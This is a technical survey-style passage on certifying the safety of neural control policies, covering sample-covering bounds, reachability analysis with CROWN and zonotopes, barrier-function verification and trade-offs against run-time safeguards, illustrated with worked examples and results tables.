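The scalar system $x'=1.2x+a$ with the policy $a=-0.5x$ shows how conservative the radius can be. Let the safe set be $|x|\le1$, with $h=1-|x|$ and $\eta=0.1$. The policy multiplies the state by 0.7 at every step, so it is safe everywhere, with a margin of $0.1+0.2|x|$. The margin's true slope is only 0.2, but the formula gives $L=1.2+0.5+0.9=2.6$ because it adds the effects of the dynamics and the policy, which partly cancel. The radius at $x=0$ is therefore 0.04 instead of 0.5, and covering the safe set takes 15 well-placed samples instead of two.

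The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Placing one sample in each cell of side 0.1 in a cube of side 2 takes 400 samples in two dimensions, 64 million in six and about four quadrillion in twelve. The balls must also be larger in higher dimensions, because a cell's corners are 0.07 from its centre in two dimensions and 0.12 in six. With $L=2.6$, every sample in six dimensions would need a margin of at least 0.32.

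If the constraints and the policy do not change with time, a designer can pool the states from all time steps, so each trajectory supplies many samples. With 200 states per trajectory, the 64 million samples would still require at least 320,000 trajectories, and probably far more, because trajectories that converge to a target cluster near it.

To certify a particular policy, a designer needs the margin at each sample, an enclosure of the reachable safe states, and upper bounds on all the constants in the formula for $L$. The designer must then check that the balls cover the enclosure. The policy's constant $L_\pi$ is hard to bound tightly. A simple bound multiplies the largest stretching factors of all layers, so four layers that can each stretch a vector threefold give a bound of 81, even if the network never stretches any input that much. Wu and Drgoňa do not report these constants for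 their trained policies or check coverage.

### The experiments

Wu and Drgoňa trained policies for three tasks with increasing numbers of samples.

| Task | State variables | Training samples | Result | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot among obstacles | 3 | 100 to 1,000 maps | No violations with 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 50 to 300 starting states | 3.6% failed to converge with 50; no violations with 100 | 1,000 |
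| Linearised quadcopter | 12 | 6 to 16 starting states | All runs reached hover with 16 | 2,000 |

Violations fell steadily as the number of samples grew in all three tasks. In the linear and quadcopter tasks, the version with the second training stage violated constraints less often than ordinary DPC. These results are good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence for the theorem, because a thousand runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

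The robot experiment tests the policy on unseen maps, which the theorem does not cover. The training samples are random maps, and every run starts from the same position. A certified ball contains nearby robot positions on one map, so it does not guarantee safety on other maps. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten obstacles on the grid's 100 cells, too many to sample, so success on unseen maps must come from the network's ordinary ability to generalise.

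Sixteen samples are also far too few to plausibly cover the quadcopter's starting states. If those states filled a cube in all 12 variables, the cube would have 4,096 corners, and at least one of the 16 balls would have to contain 256 or more of them. That requires a radius longer than the cube's side.

### Certificates for policies trained as a black box

A designer who knows the dynamics can compute the same margins and Lipschitz constants for a policy trained with PPO, because Wu and Drgoňa's proof uses the dynamics and the finished network but not how training found the network's parameters. The proof therefore does not support what they argue about black-box methods such as reinforcement learning, that they are structurally unable to provide certificates of this kind.

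Training does not always need the derivatives of a system model to produce a policy that can be proved safe. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) verified a lane-keeping policy trained without those derivatives, using a constrained version of PPO. The policy was verified safe for 80 steps on 98.6% of the regions that made up its starting set, although the proof itself required a model.

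It is reasonable to make the weaker claim that a deterministic certificate requires a model of the system, and that if the model is differentiable, training can use its gradient to raise the margins where the proof fails.

### Propagating sets through the policy

The covering argument includes states that any admissible action could reach, but only those the policy itself can reach matter. Reachability analysis encloses these states by passing a set of starting states through the policy and the dynamics, step by step. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe from those starting states over the steps analyzed. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this as a scalable way to verify learned policies but notes that early versions often produced enclosures that were much too large.

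The scalar system illustrates the problem when $x$ starts between −0.1 and 0.1. The action $-0.5x$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and adding this interval to that of $1.2x$ gives a next state between −0.17 and 0.17. The true range is −0.07 to 0.07. Interval arithmetic does not account for the action always opposing the state, so the bound grows by a factor of 1.7 per step and leaves the safe set at the fifth step, while the true range shrinks.

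Training on loose bounds can also push the policy in the wrong direction. For the policy $a=-\theta x$ with positive $\theta$, the interval bound grows by a factor of $1.2+\theta$ per step. Gradient descent on this bound lowers $\theta$ towards zero, where the system is unstable. The true factor is $|1.2-\theta|$, which falls as $\theta$ rises towards 1.2.

The *CROWN* method bounds a policy network's action with linear functions of the state, which preserves the connection between the two. For example, the common activation function $\max(0,z)$ lies between 0 and $(z+1)/2$ for $z$ from −1 to 1. CROWN combines such bounds backwards from the network's output to its input. The final bounds are differentiable in the policy's parameters, so training can backpropagate from the edge of a reachable set to the network's weights.

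Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train policies on such bounds alone, without a reward. Their loss rewards reaching the goal, penalises overlap with obstacles and includes the volume of the reachable sets,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{vol}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\prod_i\big(\overline x_{t,i}-\underline x_{t,i}\big),$$

where $\underline x_{t,i}$ and $\overline x_{t,i}$ are the lower and upper bounds on state variable $i$. In one test, a vehicle with three state variables had to pass two obstacles. Its starting state was uncertain by ±0.1 in each variable. A neural policy reached the goal in 24 steps, and its enclosures stayed clear of both obstacles. A linear policy also avoided the obstacles in every sampled run, but its enclosures overlapped with one, so the proof failed.

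A safe policy isn't necessarily easy to verify, but training can make it easier to verify without changing its behaviour much. Two policies trained with volume weights of 4 and 0.05 drove almost identically, but CROWN gave much tighter bounds for the one with the higher weight.

Chaudhury and colleagues also extended a finite proof indefinitely by adding a loss term that pushes successive reachable sets to stop moving near the goal. In their example, the enclosure at step 23 lay entirely inside the one at step 22, so the vehicle can never leave that set. The set was about 5.5 units long, compared with 1 for the goal region. The method also worked on a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps. The dynamics included no disturbance after the start. All these loss terms are soft penalties, so a designer still has to check the final bounds.

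### Longer horizons and their cost

Wu and colleagues (a different Wu) combine a standard safe reinforcement learning loss with a penalty on reachable sets that touch unsafe states. They first train the policy to be verifiably safe for one step, then two, and so on. A buffer stores regions that came close to failing at earlier steps, so that later training does not undo the safety already achieved. To save memory, they compute a long horizon in segments and backpropagate only through the last one. If some starting regions remain unverified, they train additional policies for those regions and choose between policies once, at the start of each run.

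The table compares this method with five safe reinforcement learning algorithms. "Verified steps" is the longest horizon over which the proof covers all starting states. Each baseline entry is the best result among the five, so the two baseline columns can refer to different algorithms.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps, baseline | Verified steps, trained on bounds | Return, baseline | Return, trained on bounds |
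|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 4 | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

In lane following, the baseline with the return of 383 was already verifiable for 80 steps on 99.8% of the starting regions. The fully verified policy had a 44% lower return, so requiring verification on the last few regions can reduce the return substantially. On the other tasks, the return fell slightly or not at all.

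The proof for the full quadrotor covers only 3% of a 500-step episode. Ten million sampled starting states produced no violations over the whole episode, which is strong statistical evidence but not a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than invariance. The guarantee is also for a neural network that approximates the dynamics, so a proof for the physical quadrotor would need a bound on that network's error.

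### Training with zonotopes

Althoff's research group, which also works on the zonotope safeguards, trains policies for verifiability without differentiating the dynamics. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) surround each observed state with a zonotope that covers all sensor errors up to a size $\epsilon$. They pass the zonotope through the policy to enclose every action the errors could cause. The machine executes the central action, which training improves using an ordinary critic. An added loss penalises the logarithm of the action set's width, which pulls the set's outer points towards the centre. A variant that needs more computation also passes the set through the critic.

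The resulting policies remained verifiable for errors up to nine times as large as policies from other training methods did. Training against adversarial examples, which are individual errors chosen to do the most harm, helped against the same kind of attack but did not improve the verified worst-case return. The set-based policies were also much faster to verify. The table gives the verification time in seconds for a navigation task with four verification programs; a dash means that the program could not verify the policy.

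| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423 | 130 | – | – |
| Set-based | 2.0 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 1,903 |

The variant that needs less computation took less than twice as long to train as the standard algorithm. But the policies can be cautious, and the one for a vertical quadrotor reached its goal more slowly. Wendl and colleagues note that policies must still be verified after training and that current verification programs cannot handle many common benchmarks with complex dynamics.

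A proof that checks only discrete time steps does not cover the motion between them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) covers this motion for continuous-time systems. The method approximates the motion between steps with a simple polynomial and adds an interval that provably contains the remaining error. It uses CROWN to compute bounds for neural networks. The calculation runs in parallel on graphics processors and is differentiable, so training can penalise large reachable sets. Shen and Chou report evaluations with up to 72 dimensions. However, their planner uses the same sets while the robot is operating, so it still solves an optimisation problem at run time.

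### Verifying a neural barrier function

To verify a neural barrier function, a program must bound both the network's value and its gradient at every state where the value is non-negative. Earlier verifiers used logical solvers or mixed-integer optimisation, which scale poorly with network size.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds of the CROWN type to the barrier function's gradient. The gradient is a product of one Jacobian per layer, and a product of two uncertain numbers is not linear, so the method uses *McCormick relaxation* to bound the product by linear functions. For example, if $p\ge1$ and $q\ge3$, then $(p-1)(q-3)\ge0$, so $pq\ge3p+q-3$. Combining these bounds with bounds on the dynamics turns the barrier condition into a linear check over a small region of states.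 If the check fails, the program divides the region and tries again.

The method verified larger networks than the best logical solvers could, and it works with many activation functions. Vertovec and colleagues identify the number of state variables as the other bottleneck. Dividing the state space into regions still takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, as it does in the covering argument.

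Their check shows that at each state some admissible input satisfies the condition, so a controller still has to find that input. To certify a policy that runs without a filter, the designer would insert the policy's action into the condition and bound the policy network too. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) goes further by using zonotopes to train and verify a barrier network at the same time.

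### Comparison with run-time safeguards

The methods differ most in how much they compute in operation and how long their proofs hold.

| Method | Computation at each control step | Duration of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time safeguard | Network plus a safety check or optimisation | Unlimited |
| Cover of sampled states | Network only | Training horizon, or unlimited if the covered set is invariant |
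| Reachable sets of the policy | Network only | Verified horizon, or unlimited if a later set lies inside an earlier one |
| Barrier function verified for the policy | Network only | Unlimited |

A verified policy suits a small onboard computer and a fixed task. Even slight retraining of the network requires a new proof, while a safeguard stays valid for any policy. A new obstacle changes the safety specification, so both methods need new calculations. A safeguard may be able to update its safe set between control steps, whereas even the fastest verification in the navigation task took two seconds.

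Loose bounds make both approaches conservative. A safeguard rejects some safe actions in operation, while training favours policies that are easier to verify, as the lower return in lane following suggests. The designer can reduce the effect on training with a slower, more precise verifier, because the proof has no real-time deadline.

A policy can be safe even if the proof fails. The designer can divide the starting set into smaller regions, tighten the bounds or continue training on the regions that failed. If the proof still fails for a few regions, the machine can run the policy alone when it starts in a verified region and with a safeguard otherwise. This requires a safe set for the safeguard, but saves the safeguard's computing time on most runs.
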